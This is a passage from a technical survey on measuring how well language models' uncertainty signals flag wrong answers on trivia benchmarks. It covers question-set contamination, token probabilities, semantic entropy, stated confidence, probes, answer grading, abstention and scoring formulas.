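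Among question sets for language models, PopQA is the most similar to the random city pairs, because its facts were sampled at random within each relation. It is a fair sample of part of Wikidata, but its questions may not resemble what users ask. Natural Questions is closer to what users ask, but its short-answer version leaves out every question that needs a longer answer.

### Questions the model has already seen

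A trivia test relies on facts that could have appeared in the model's training data. If the questions also appeared there with their answers, the test is contaminated. The model may then reproduce the memorized answers with high confidence, which raises its accuracy and can make the uncertainty measure look better than it would on new questions. This effect is largest for subjects whose questions have been copied most widely on the web.

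Gema and colleagues found a possible sign of contamination in MMLU. In professional law and formal logic, some models agreed with the answer key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. A model has no good way to reach a wrong key by reasoning, so they suggest that these models had memorised it. Epoch AI also suspects contamination in the SimpleQA Verified results of the Chinese model Qwen3-Max-Instruct.

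It is difficult to prove that a set of questions was not in a model's training data. Mosolova and Seddah searched FineWeb2, a 20-terabyte collection of web text, for the name of the quiz site they had used and found only 214 mentions, but copies of the questions could also circulate without the site's name. They also took the models' middling scores as a sign that the questions were unfamiliar, though not as conclusive evidence.

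Keeping questions private protects them better. Artificial Analysis has published only part of AA-Omniscience, and its agent can write new questions when the old ones become too familiar or too easy. But outsiders cannot check the unpublished part for duplicates, wrong answer keys or odd labels. Haas and colleagues could find the Colombian municipalities only because OpenAI had released all of SimpleQA.

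### Criteria for choosing a set

The choice of question set depends partly on the model's accuracy. A small open model still makes enough errors on TriviaQA or Natural Questions to test an uncertainty measure, and its results can be compared with earlier work. For a leading model, SimpleQA Verified or AA-Omniscience is a better starting point. Both date from 2025, so it is worth first checking how many of a hundred questions the model gets wrong.

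Claims about calibration require questions that were not filtered by difficulty, ideally a random sample of the questions users ask the system. Filtered sets are more defensible for comparing two uncertainty measures on the same model, since both are tested on the same questions. The AUROC values may still be lower than they would be in ordinary use.

Comparing domains is the most demanding use of a question set. The set should have clear domain labels, similar answer types across domains, no near-duplicates, and an answer key checked separately in each subject. None of these sets meets all four requirements. Mintaka has the same number of questions in each topic but tests more than recall. TriviaRoomQA has the most detailed labels but uses multiple choice. SimpleQA Verified has a carefully checked key but few history questions, and AA-Omniscience has 1,000 questions per domain, which outsiders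 can only partly inspect. A researcher who finds that an uncertainty measure fails in one domain should therefore repeat the test on a second set with different weaknesses before attributing the failure to the subject.

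## Collecting answers and uncertainty scores

For each question, a researcher has to record the answer to grade and at least one uncertainty signal. The signals differ in how much computation and what access to the model they need, and details of the set-up can change which one looks best.

### Token probabilities

A model writes one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. If the answer $s$ to a question $x$ consists of the tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$, its sequence probability is

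$$p(s\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(t_i\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Each extra token multiplies the result by a number below one, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones with the same meaning. The usual correction is to take the geometric mean:

$$\bar p(s\mid x)=p(s\mid x)^{1/n}=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)$$

This is the length-normalised probability, and its inverse is called perplexity. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) also uses the lowest token probability in the answer.

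None of these scores can separate uncertainty about the fact from uncertainty about the wording. Suppose a model names France's longest river with the words "It is the Loire", where each word is one token. "It" may have a probability of only 0.2 because the sentence could begin in many ways, while the other words each have 0.99. Or "Loire" may have 0.2 because the model is uncertain about the river, while the other words each have 0.99. In both cases the sequence probability is 0.19, the length-normalised probability is 0.66 and the lowest token probability is 0.2. Asking for the bare answer avoids much of this problem. It also helps with grading, since some graders are sensitive to answer length.

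Token probabilities add no cost, because the model computes them anyway. Many commercial services do not release them, however.

### Repeated answers

Consistency measures use the variation among a model's repeated answers to the same question. This variation depends on the temperature, a constant that divides the model's raw token scores before the model converts them to probabilities. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so the answers should all be identical. At temperature 1, it draws each token at random according to the probabilities it computed.

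The simplest consistency measure is the share of repeats that match the answer to be graded. A more general one is the entropy over sampled answers, often called naive entropy. With $M$ samples $s_1,\dots,s_M$, the estimate is

$$H\approx-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log p(s_j\mid x)$$

and researchers often use the length-normalised probability here as well. Naive entropy treats "Loire" and "It is the Loire" as different answers, so a model that varies its wording looks uncertain.

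Semantic entropy removes this effect by grouping the samples by meaning. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, describe the procedure. A program takes the samples one by one and has a second, usually smaller, model compare each with the groups formed so far. A sample joins a group if it and a member of that group each imply the other, and otherwise starts a new group. If group $k$ ends up with $m_k$ of the $M$ samples, then

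$$\text{SE}=-\sum_k\frac{m_k}{M}\ln\frac{m_k}{M}$$

Suppose that seven of ten samples name the Loire, two the Rhône and one the Seine. Then

$$\text{SE}=-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)=0.25+0.32+0.23=0.80$$

Semantic entropy is measured in nats here because the logarithms are natural. Ten samples that all name the Loire have a semantic entropy of 0, and ten that each name a different river have the maximum, $\ln 10=2.30$. Bouchard and Chauhan divide the entropy by this maximum and subtract the result from 1 to get a confidence, which is 0.65 for the 7-2-1 split.

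Without the grouping, the same ten samples would look much more varied. If the seven Loire answers used three wordings, which appeared three, two and two times, counting each wording separately would raise the entropy from 0.80 to 1.56 nats.

Kossen and colleagues print a formula for semantic entropy that divides each count by the number of groups instead of the number of samples. In the example, this would give "shares" of 2.3, 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to more than one.

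Another version weights each group by the sequence probabilities of its distinct answers. It requires token probabilities and seems to add little on trivia. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) compared the two versions on TriviaQA in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, using three models and five samples per question, and the AUROC values of the two versions differed by at most 0.012.

Semantic entropy has one value per question, whichever answer is graded. In the example, it is 0.80 for both "Loire" and "Seine", while the share of matching samples is 0.7 for "Loire" and 0.1 for "Seine". Tao and colleagues left semantic entropy out of their comparison partly for this reason.

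### A mistake repeated ten times

If the model names the Seine in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is

$$-\tfrac{10}{10}\ln\tfrac{10}{10}=0$$

which is the same score as for ten correct answers. Every consistency measure has this limit, because it compares the model's answers only with each other. More samples do not help, since a model that always says "Seine" will say it a hundred times too.

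*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. It reports a mean semantic entropy of 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. The AUROC was only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. The test used five samples, a temperature of 0.7 and a cutoff that excluded the least likely tokens. The temperature and the cutoff both reduce variation, so the settings may explain part of the weak result.

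Researchers do not yet know why models repeat some errors so consistently. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) suggests that the cause may be misconceptions in the training data or biases from later supervised training, and calls for controlled experiments.

### Asking the model

Another approach is to have the model assess its own answer. The probability of "True" that Kadavath and colleagues recorded is usually called P(True):

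$$P(\text{True})=p(\text{“True”}\mid x,s,\text{verification prompt})$$

The simplest form of P(True) takes one short extra query and access to token probabilities. Many researchers use a longer prompt that also lists other sampled answers to the same question. Kossen and colleagues add graded examples, from which the model can learn that varied samples often accompany a wrong answer. With the sampled answers included, P(True) is partly a consistency measure and takes about as much compute as one. Results for "P(True)" in two papers may therefore come from quite different procedures.

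When token probabilities are unavailable, the model can judge an answer in words. Bouchard and Chauhan convert "Incorrect", "I am not sure" and "Correct" to 0, 0.5 and 1. With only three possible scores, many right and wrong answers get the same one, which limits how well the scores can rank them.

To get a stated confidence, researchers instead ask the model for a number. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* uses a prompt that requests an answer and then a confidence from 0 ("pure guess") to 100 ("certain"). If the model writes $v$, its confidence is $c=v/100$. This works with any model that returns text and uses a few extra tokens, but the numbers are often close to the top of the scale. Tao and colleagues also had a second model rate how uncertain an answer sounded from words such as "probably" and "might".

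### Classifiers trained on internal activations

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A researcher can save the hidden state $h$ at one token and train a small classifier, or probe, to predict from it whether the answer is right. The simplest is a logistic regression,

$$P(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h+b)}}$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The probe needs access to the model's internals, which in practice usually means an open model, and a set of graded answers to learn from. After training, it costs almost nothing to run.

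Kossen and colleagues train probes to predict whether semantic entropy is high or low, which doesn't require graded answers. The probes' AUROC was 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and question set, and only slightly lower when they used the hidden state before the first word of the answer. They worked suspiciously well on BioASQ, a biomedical set with many yes-or-no questions, where a probe could predict low entropy just by recognising the format. Kossen and colleagues suspect that probes trained on graded answers can similarly rely on recognising subjects in which the model is usually right. Such a probe would score well in a test with many domains without detecting which individual answers are wrong.

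Hidden states may contain signs of uncertainty that a model's answers do not show. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Qwen model that repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a maths question while its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. This is only one example, but it is consistent with the advantage of probes on TruthfulQA.

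| Signal | Access | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, with or without length normalisation | Token probabilities | None |
| Entropy over sampled answers | Token probabilities | Usually five to ten more answers |
| Semantic entropy | Text only | Usually five to ten more answers, plus comparisons of meaning |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short query, or several more answers if the prompt lists samples |
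| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens |
| Hedging words | Text only | One query to a second model |
| Trained classifier | Internal activations | Almost none after training |

### Settings that change the result

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most benchmarks ask for stated confidence with a single prompt, even though the numbers are sensitive to wording. The format of the request may also matter. Twenty of the 33 models in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* also took a test that asked them to keep or withdraw each answer. Their AUROC on that test had no correlation with their AUROC from stated percentages. DeepSeek-R1, for example, withdrew 95% of its correct answers, but its percentages had an AUROC of 0.769. The two tests used different questions, so the format is not the only possible cause.

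SimpleQA prompts models for a "best guess" and a confidence score. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) used a version of this prompt and found that models from several companies consistently gave high confidence to wrong answers. When a model answered that it did not know, its confidence was almost always near zero. Counting these refusals as errors raises AUROC, even though the confidence scores may be no better at identifying mistakes among real answers.

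A model asked for its confidence before answering can only estimate whether it will get the question right, while a model asked afterwards can judge a particular answer. The later judgment can come in the same reply as the answer, as in the *Atlas*, or in a separate query, as in the study by Kumaran and colleagues. That study gave each model the question and its own answer again, then had it choose one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Researchers should report which method they used, because results from one are not evidence about the others.

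Letting the model reason before it answers can improve the uncertainty scores. Tao and colleagues compared versions of the Qwen3 models with and without reasoning and found better calibration and somewhat better ranking with reasoning. Their questions included many on mathematics and physics, so the gain on trivia could be smaller. Reasoning also makes token probabilities harder to interpret. If the model has already written "so it must be the Seine", the word "Seine" in its final answer will have a high probability even if the model was uncertain earlier.

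Consistency measures also depend on the number of samples. A model that would give a different answer one time in ten will still give the same answer in all ten samples 35% of the time. With two samples, semantic entropy can take only two values, 0 and 0.69, so many questions get the same score. On TriviaQA, Ciosek and colleagues found that going from two samples to five raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.73 for Llama 2, from 0.70 to 0.78 for Llama 3.2 and from 0.64 to 0.69 for Mistral Small. They also propose a statistical estimator that allows for answers the samples may have missed. It reached the same AUROC with 41% fewer samples, averaged over their question sets.

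When a model is sampled several times per question, evaluators must choose which answer to grade. Ciosek and colleagues followed Farquhar and colleagues in drawing the samples at temperature 1.0 and grading a separate answer generated at 0.1. Lamb and colleagues object that this takes the uncertainty from one distribution and the answer from another, so they grade the most confident group of answers with the same meaning instead. The choice matters little when nine of ten samples agree, but when they split 4-3-3, the separate answer could easily belong to one of the smaller groups.

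Commercial services can return different replies to the same question even at temperature 0. *I-CALM* (2026) asked GPT-4o mini each multiple-choice question ten times at temperature 0 and used the most common answer and the median confidence. These repeats reduce technical noise and should not serve as samples for semantic entropy.

### The 980 missing confidence values

A model's stated confidence is text, so a program called a parser has to extract the number. In the first version of *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, the parser spoiled the results for one model, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B.

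The parser first looked for the word "Confidence:" followed by a number. If it found none, it took the first whole number between 0 and 100 anywhere in the reply. If that failed too, it recorded a default of 50. It recorded this default for 980 of the model's 1,500 answers, and the analysis treated each one as the model's own confidence.

The AUROC was 0.530, barely above chance, and the model's confidence was the most variable of all 33 models. The author described this profile as a distinct way for a model to fail, and concluded that training matters more than size because the much smaller GPT-oss-20B had done well. A later reanalysis found the inserted values. The remaining 518 genuine values had an AUROC of 0.800, and the author withdrew both claims.

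The inserted values explain almost all of the drop. Genuine values made up about 35% of the data, so only about 12% of the pairs of right and wrong answers contained two of them. The other 88% contained at least one 50. The model was right about 90% of the time whether or not it had stated a confidence, so the 50s fell on right and wrong answers in the same proportions, and these pairs were close to a coin toss. The expected AUROC is therefore

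$$0.12\times 0.800+0.88\times 0.5=0.54$$

The variability has a similar explanation. If the genuine values were around 95, mixing them with 980 values of 50 would produce a standard deviation of about 21, close to the 21.3 reported in the first version.

The corrected figure of 0.800 describes only the questions for which the model stated a confidence. These questions are not a random sample, because the share of missing values ranged from 59% in natural science to 74% in factual recall.

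Three checks would have caught the error early:

- Count the missing values for each model and domain before computing any score. GPT-oss-120B had 980, and all the other models together had five.
- Inspect the distribution of the confidence values. A column of 980 identical fifties is hard to miss, especially when the model never writes that number itself.
- Never impute silently. Leave missing values blank, report how many there are, and if an analysis has to fill them in, also give the result without them.

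Reading some raw replies also helps, because a parser can extract the wrong number as well as miss one entirely. For 82 of DeepSeek-R1's answers, the parser took a confidence score from the middle of the model's reasoning instead of the final one. Using the final scores changed the AUROC only from 0.769 to 0.766. It was possible to check this, and to find the larger error, because the raw replies were still available.

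### How the signals compare

Recent studies disagree about which signal works best, even on the same question set. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) both used TriviaQA, as did Ciosek and colleagues. The table gives AUROC values from these studies, and those from Ciosek and colleagues are for five samples per question.

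| Study | Model | Sequence probability | P(True) | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciosek and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Ciosek and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Ciosek and colleagues | Mistral Small 24B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Srey and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Srey and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
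| Srey and colleagues | Ministral 8B | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Grünefeld and colleagues | Mean of four models | not reported | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Two of the studies tested Llama 3.2 3B. Ciosek and colleagues found that P(True) performed clearly better than sequence probability, while Srey and colleagues found the reverse. The results for sequence probability differ by 0.16 between the two studies, more than twice the gap between sequence probability and semantic entropy in Srey and colleagues' study. Length normalisation cannot explain this difference, since it added only 0.01 to 0.02 in Srey and colleagues' results. The studies also generated and graded answers differently, so the cause is hard to isolate.

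Semantic entropy comes first or a close second in the first six rows, but Grünefeld and colleagues found it only slightly better than chance. They suggest that a model can be equally confident in right and wrong answers when it recalls facts. That would not explain why the other studies got much higher values on the same question set. P(True) is the least predictable of the three. For Llama 2 it scored below 0.5, which means the model tended to rate its wrong answers as more likely to be true than its right ones.

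Trained classifiers did best in the comparisons where Srey and colleagues included them. Their own method, which tracks how hidden states vary from layer to layer, scored 0.87 to 0.89 on TriviaQA. Unlike the other signals, it had the advantage of learning from graded answers. Such classifiers usually do worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

None of these three comparisons includes stated confidence. Tao and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice questions, where hedging words gave better calibration and ranking than stated numbers or token probabilities. For small models, part of that advantage came from replies that ignored the instructions. The judging model rated these replies as uncertain, and many were also wrong. Among the 33 models in the *Atlas*, the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6, so a result for one model is weak evidence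 about another.

Bouchard and Chauhan found that asking a model to judge answers in words worked much less well than measuring consistency. On Natural Questions, keeping only answers with a consistency score above 0.6 raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro from 28% to 63%, while filtering by verbal judgments made almost no difference. Gemini 1.0 Pro is an old model, and newer ones may judge answers better.

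*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that whether stated confidence or token probability performs better can depend on how the researcher measures them, even when the answers are the same. A fair comparison therefore has to compute every signal on the same graded answers, rather than rely on numbers from separate papers, and ideally repeat the test with a second prompt.

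## Grading answers against the key

After collecting the answers and signals, a researcher needs a grader to decide which answers are right. AUROC and calibration compare the signal with the grader's verdicts, so grading errors affect every score. Random errors make a good signal look worse. A poor signal can look good if the same irrelevant feature of a reply affects both the signal and the grader.

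### Matching words

The simplest grader, exact match, checks whether the reply is identical to the answer in the key or to one of its listed aliases, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. Exact match takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it depends on the quality of the alias list. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) shows several faulty entries from TriviaQA. One question asks which Canadian-born actor played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*. Its aliases are names for the Scottish district of Sutherland, so exact match would reject "Donald Sutherland" and accept "County of Sutherland". Another asks what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are, and the key reads "(Wild) at", apparently a damaged copy of "(Wild) Cat".

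Exact match also rejects a right answer inside a sentence. Word-overlap graders allow for this by measuring how many words the reply and the key have in common. Precision $P$ is the share of the reply's words that match the key, recall $R$ is the share of the key's words that appear in the reply, and the usual score combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

ROUGE-L is a variant that counts matching words only if they come in the same order in both texts. In either case, the researcher sets a threshold and grades every reply that scores above it as right.

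Suppose a model answers the fado question with "Portugal has fado as its national music". One of its seven words matches the key, so precision is 1/7, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.25. The reply fails both the F1 threshold of 0.3 that Farquhar and colleagues used and the ROUGE-L threshold of 0.5 used in several other studies. For a one-word key and a correct reply of $L$ words, F1 is $2/(L+1)$, so at a threshold of 0.3 every correct reply of six words or more fails.

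Lowering the threshold marks more wrong answers as correct. One SimpleQA key is "October 23, 2018". The wrong reply "October 24, 2018" shares two of its three words with the key, which gives an F1 of 0.67. That is far above the score of the correct sentence about Portugal, so no threshold can grade both replies correctly.

Using ROUGE-L recall alone removes the penalty for long replies, but it also gives full marks to "Portugal, Spain or Italy" when the key is "Portugal". ROUGE-2 compares pairs of words, and BLEU compares sequences of up to four. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the standard programs return zero when either text has fewer than two words for ROUGE-2 or four for BLEU, so "Portugal" scores zero against "Portugal". Most of the keys in the sets they examined have only one or two words.

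### Comparing meanings

To group repeated answers for semantic entropy, researchers usually use an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. Lamb and colleagues give the example of a question asking whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is, where "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" are equivalent answers.

The same entailment test can compare a reply with the key, but it is less reliable when one contains more detail than the other. SimpleQA's grading instructions include a question about the episode of *Grey's Anatomy* in which two characters marry. The key is "Season 7, Episode 20: White Wedding", and "White Wedding" is an acceptable answer. A strict entailment test would reject that reply because the season number does not follow from it. AlignScore, a small model trained on entailment, paraphrase and fact-checking data, returns a score instead of a strict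 verdict and is more tolerant of such differences.

The other option is to have a language model act as judge. With the prompt that Farquhar and colleagues wrote, the judge receives the question, the expected answer and the proposed answer, and replies yes or no to whether the two answers mean the same in the context of the question, so there is no threshold to set. A judge can handle "White Wedding" and the sentence about Portugal, but additional information in an answer can make its grading inconsistent. One model correctly named Sri Prakasa as governor of Assam from February to May 1949, and added that he had stayed in office until 1950. Haas and colleagues list this among the kinds of reply that SimpleQA's original judge graded differently from one run to the next.

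### Agreement with people

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of grader with human judgments in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They took 450 replies by a small Qwen model to questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, and four people judged whether each reply meant the same as the key. The table gives agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The last column gives the rank correlation between the grader's score and reply length, from a larger experiment in the same study.

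| Grader | Threshold | Agreement with people | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.47 | −0.7 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.3 | 0.20 to 0.21 | −0.6 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Word-overlap F1 | 0.3 | 0.17 to 0.21 | −0.6 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word representations) | 0.8 | 0.13 to 0.16 | −0.7 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 1.0 | 0.71 to 0.75 | 0.0 |
| AlignScore | 0.5 | 0.82 to 0.87 | −0.1 |
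| Language model as judge | none | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.0 |
| Another person | none | 0.83 to 0.86 | not reported |

The judge and AlignScore agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The overlap scores did much worse, partly because the prompt asked for a complete sentence, and the extra words lower precision. The overlap scores would probably do better with bare answers.

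The best threshold also changed with the question set. On TriviaQA, ROUGE-L F1 had a kappa of 0.41 to 0.47 at a threshold of 0.1 and less than 0.1 at 0.3. On SimpleQA, kappa was 0.10 to 0.13 at a threshold of 0.1 and 0.38 to 0.48 at 0.3. This may be because SimpleQA has longer answers, such as full dates. If so, a single threshold will also be too strict in some domains and too lenient in others.

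Santilli and colleagues told the annotators to ignore their own knowledge and compare the reply only with the key. High agreement with the annotators therefore shows that a judge compares texts well, but not that the key is right.

### Three grades or four

A yes-or-no grade has no category for "I don't know", so SimpleQA uses three grades. Wei and colleagues illustrate them with a question asking which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, where the correct answer is Wout Weghorst.

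- Correct: the reply contains the whole answer and nothing that contradicts it. It may add the minutes in which Weghorst scored.
- Incorrect: the reply contradicts the key, even with a hedge. Naming Weghorst and adding that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect.
- Not attempted: the reply does not give the full answer but does not contradict it either, as when a model tells the user to search the web.

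AA-Omniscience adds a grade for partially correct replies, which are accurate but have the wrong level of detail. For the question about the heating value of coal coke, the key is 24.8, and Jackson and colleagues would grade "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. The boundary is hard to apply consistently. In their instructions, "100.2 million" is correct for a key of "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct for a key of 28 million. They also grade "1.5" as incorrect when the key is version 1.5.0 of a program, although that reply is accurate and only lacks detail.

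AUROC requires two classes, so anyone using these grades must count partially correct answers as either right or wrong. The safest approach is to compute AUROC both ways. If the two results lead to different conclusions about a domain, those conclusions may depend more on the level of detail in its answers than on the uncertainty signal.

### Hedges, extra detail, names and numbers

Haas and colleagues rewrote the grading rules for SimpleQA Verified after looking for replies that the original judge graded inconsistently. They had the judge grade each reply ten times at a temperature of 2.0, which makes its output highly variable, and read the replies whose ten grades differed most.

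The rule for hedged replies changed most. The original instructions give an example reply that offers three possible pairs of names for Barack Obama's daughters, only one of them correct, and grade it as incorrect. The revised instructions grade a nearly identical reply as not attempted because it does not commit to any pair. If a model mentions several candidates and then settles on one, the judge grades that one.

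This matters for an uncertainty test because a model that can't choose between three answers will usually have low confidence. The old rule counts such a reply as an error, which a good signal detects easily. The new rule may exclude the reply from the calculation, so AUROC can fall even though neither the model nor the signal has changed.

Extra detail no longer counts against a reply unless it contradicts the key. Under both versions of the rules, the judge accepts misspelled names, "Michelle" as the name of Obama's wife, and "San Francisco" when the key is "San Francisco, California". It also accepts an answer that leaves out details the question did not request. Haas and colleagues corrected the key where its dates were more or less precise than the question required.

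Numbers needed a different solution. The original rule required a reply to be correct to the last significant figure of the key, so a key of "120k" allowed anything that rounds to 120,000, while a key of 8,282 allowed no error at all. The revised key states an accepted range for each question:

| Type of number | Accepted error | Share of numeric questions reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Small counts (up to 50) and exact quantities | None | 44% |
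| Medium-sized quantities, generally 51 to 10,000 | About 1% | 42% |
| Larger quantities | About 5% | 6% |
| Identifiers, codes and faulty entries | No range given | 8% |

Under the new rule, the judge accepts 8,333 as the number of UN Volunteers on certain missions in 2019, because the key's answer is 8,282 and the accepted range runs from 8,199 to 8,365. The ranges are still somewhat arbitrary, since a number just above 10,000 gets about five times the margin of a number just below 10,000. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, but the key accepts any figure within about 105,000 of the official 2,111,578. A vague reply such as "more than 50k" counts as not attempted under both the old and new rules.

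Numeric answers are more common in some domains than in others, so changing the rule for grading them can alter the comparison between domains. Researchers who reuse a set's questions should therefore use its grading instructions too, or report the change.

### When the model does not answer

Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. In Haas and colleagues' 2025 results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5%. Their accuracy on the questions they attempted was similar, at 55.9% for Gemini and 54.1% for Claude. But Claude's figure covers only the roughly 355 questions it did not decline, while Gemini's covers almost the whole set.

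Dropping the unanswered questions also changes AUROC. Take the eight invented answers used earlier to work through the scores, which had an AUROC of 0.78. If the model had declined the two questions where its confidence was lowest, 0.5 and 0.4, it would have avoided two errors. The remaining answers are:

| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right |

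The remaining answers form eight right-wrong pairs. The signal rates the right answer as more certain in 4.5 of them, counting ties as half, so AUROC falls to 0.56. The model behaved sensibly, but its signal now looks barely better than chance because the errors it detected most easily are gone.

Counting refusals as wrong has the opposite problem because it raises AUROC. Neither number is suitable for comparing models that attempt very different shares of the questions.

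To compare two models fairly, a researcher can use only the questions that both attempted. For Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, this leaves at most about 355 of the 1,000 questions, and fewer than 100 in many topics. The shared questions are also likely to be easier than the rest. Alternatively, the researcher can plot a risk-coverage curve for each model over the whole set, placing refusals after all the answers. Each curve then ends at the model's attempt rate, which shows the difference in coverage.

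The researcher can also try to prevent refusals, as SimpleQA's "best guess" prompt does by offering no option to decline. If the models comply, every signal is tested on the same questions and the low-confidence errors stay in the test. But users would not normally see a forced guess, and some models decline anyway. AA-Omniscience uses the opposite instruction, that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The lowest attempt rate among the 36 models in its first results was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%. Because the instructions differ, attempt rates from the two tests are not comparable.

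### Scores that count abstention

Some tests let the model decide whether to answer and include that decision in the score. Let $c$ be the number of correct answers, $i$ the number of incorrect ones and $n$ the number not attempted. SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of two shares, the correct answers among all questions and the correct answers among those attempted:

$$F=\frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}$$

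A model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A cautious model that is right on 80% of the questions it attempts can reach the same score with 19% of all questions correct.

Wei and colleagues point out a loophole, which they credit to the researcher Adam Kalai: a model always gains by guessing when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. The loophole is in fact wider than that. Attempting one more question with a chance $q$ of success adds $2q$ to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator. The score therefore rises whenever

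$$q>\frac{F}{2}$$

Claude Opus 4 had an F-score of 28.3% on SimpleQA Verified, so it would have gained from any guess with more than a 14% chance of being right. Models with lower scores gain more from wild guesses.

A direct penalty avoids this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an incorrect one costs $k$ points and a refusal earns nothing. The expected gain from answering is $q-k(1-q)$, which is positive only when

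$$q>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

With a penalty of 9, a model should answer only if it is at least 90% sure. But someone has to choose the penalty, and the right choice depends on how much harm an error does.

The Omniscience Index sets the penalty at 1. With $s$ for partially correct answers, it is

$$\text{OI}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+s+i+n}$$

The Omniscience Index runs from −100 to 100, and a model raises its expected score by answering when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. Its accuracy was 36%, below the 39% of GPT-5 and Grok 4, but it gave fewer wrong answers than they did.

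Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model refusing every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36. They suggest a penalty of 0.5 as a possible remedy. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0, while one that refused everything would still score 0. The index also gives a partially correct answer no more credit than a refusal.

The choice of scoring formula can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a higher F-score than GPT-5 Mini (28.2% against 24.6%), but it would score lower under the Omniscience formula (−41 against −6). Gemini attempted almost every question and got 27.8% of all questions right and 69.1% wrong, while GPT-5 Mini got 17.3% right and 23.1% wrong.

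Both scores evaluate one decision per question, whether to answer or decline. They don't measure how well an uncertainty signal ranks the answers a model gives, and changing the prompt can change the scores without changing that ranking. For testing an uncertainty signal, they supplement AUROC and the risk-coverage curve.

### A bias shared by grader and signal

An answer's sequence probability falls with every extra token, and its word-overlap score also falls with extra words once it contains the right ones. Suppose a model correctly answers one question with "Portugal" and another with a seven-word sentence. An overlap grader marks the short answer right and the long one wrong, and the long one will usually have the lower sequence probability too. The test then counts sequence probability as having detected an error, even though both answers were correct.

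Santilli and colleagues tested how the choice of grader affects the ranking of eight uncertainty signals. They used four models of about 7 billion parameters on TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SimpleQA and the reading-comprehension set SQuAD, and changed only the grader. The absolute rank correlation between sequence probability and reply length was about 0.9. With overlap graders, sequence probability ranked well, but so did the reply's token count used alone as a signal. With AlignScore or a language model as judge, token count ranked last and the order of the other signals changed. The new order was fairly stable across AlignScore, the judge and ROUGE-L recall, the three graders that hardly depend on length.

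Trained classifiers can pick up the same bias. Santilli and colleagues trained one probe on correctness labels from ROUGE-L and another on labels from a judge. The first probe's scores had an absolute correlation of 0.7 with reply length, while the second's had no correlation with it. A probe trained on a poor grader's labels may therefore do well in a test that uses the same grader because it has learned to recognise long replies.

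Answer length can sometimes be informative, though. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 signals using an average over several judges, and answer length was still among the top three in 31% of their comparisons. They suggest that a model may write more when it does not know the answer. Their models and question sets were different, so this does not contradict the other result, but it is a reason not to dismiss every link between length and errors as a grading artefact.

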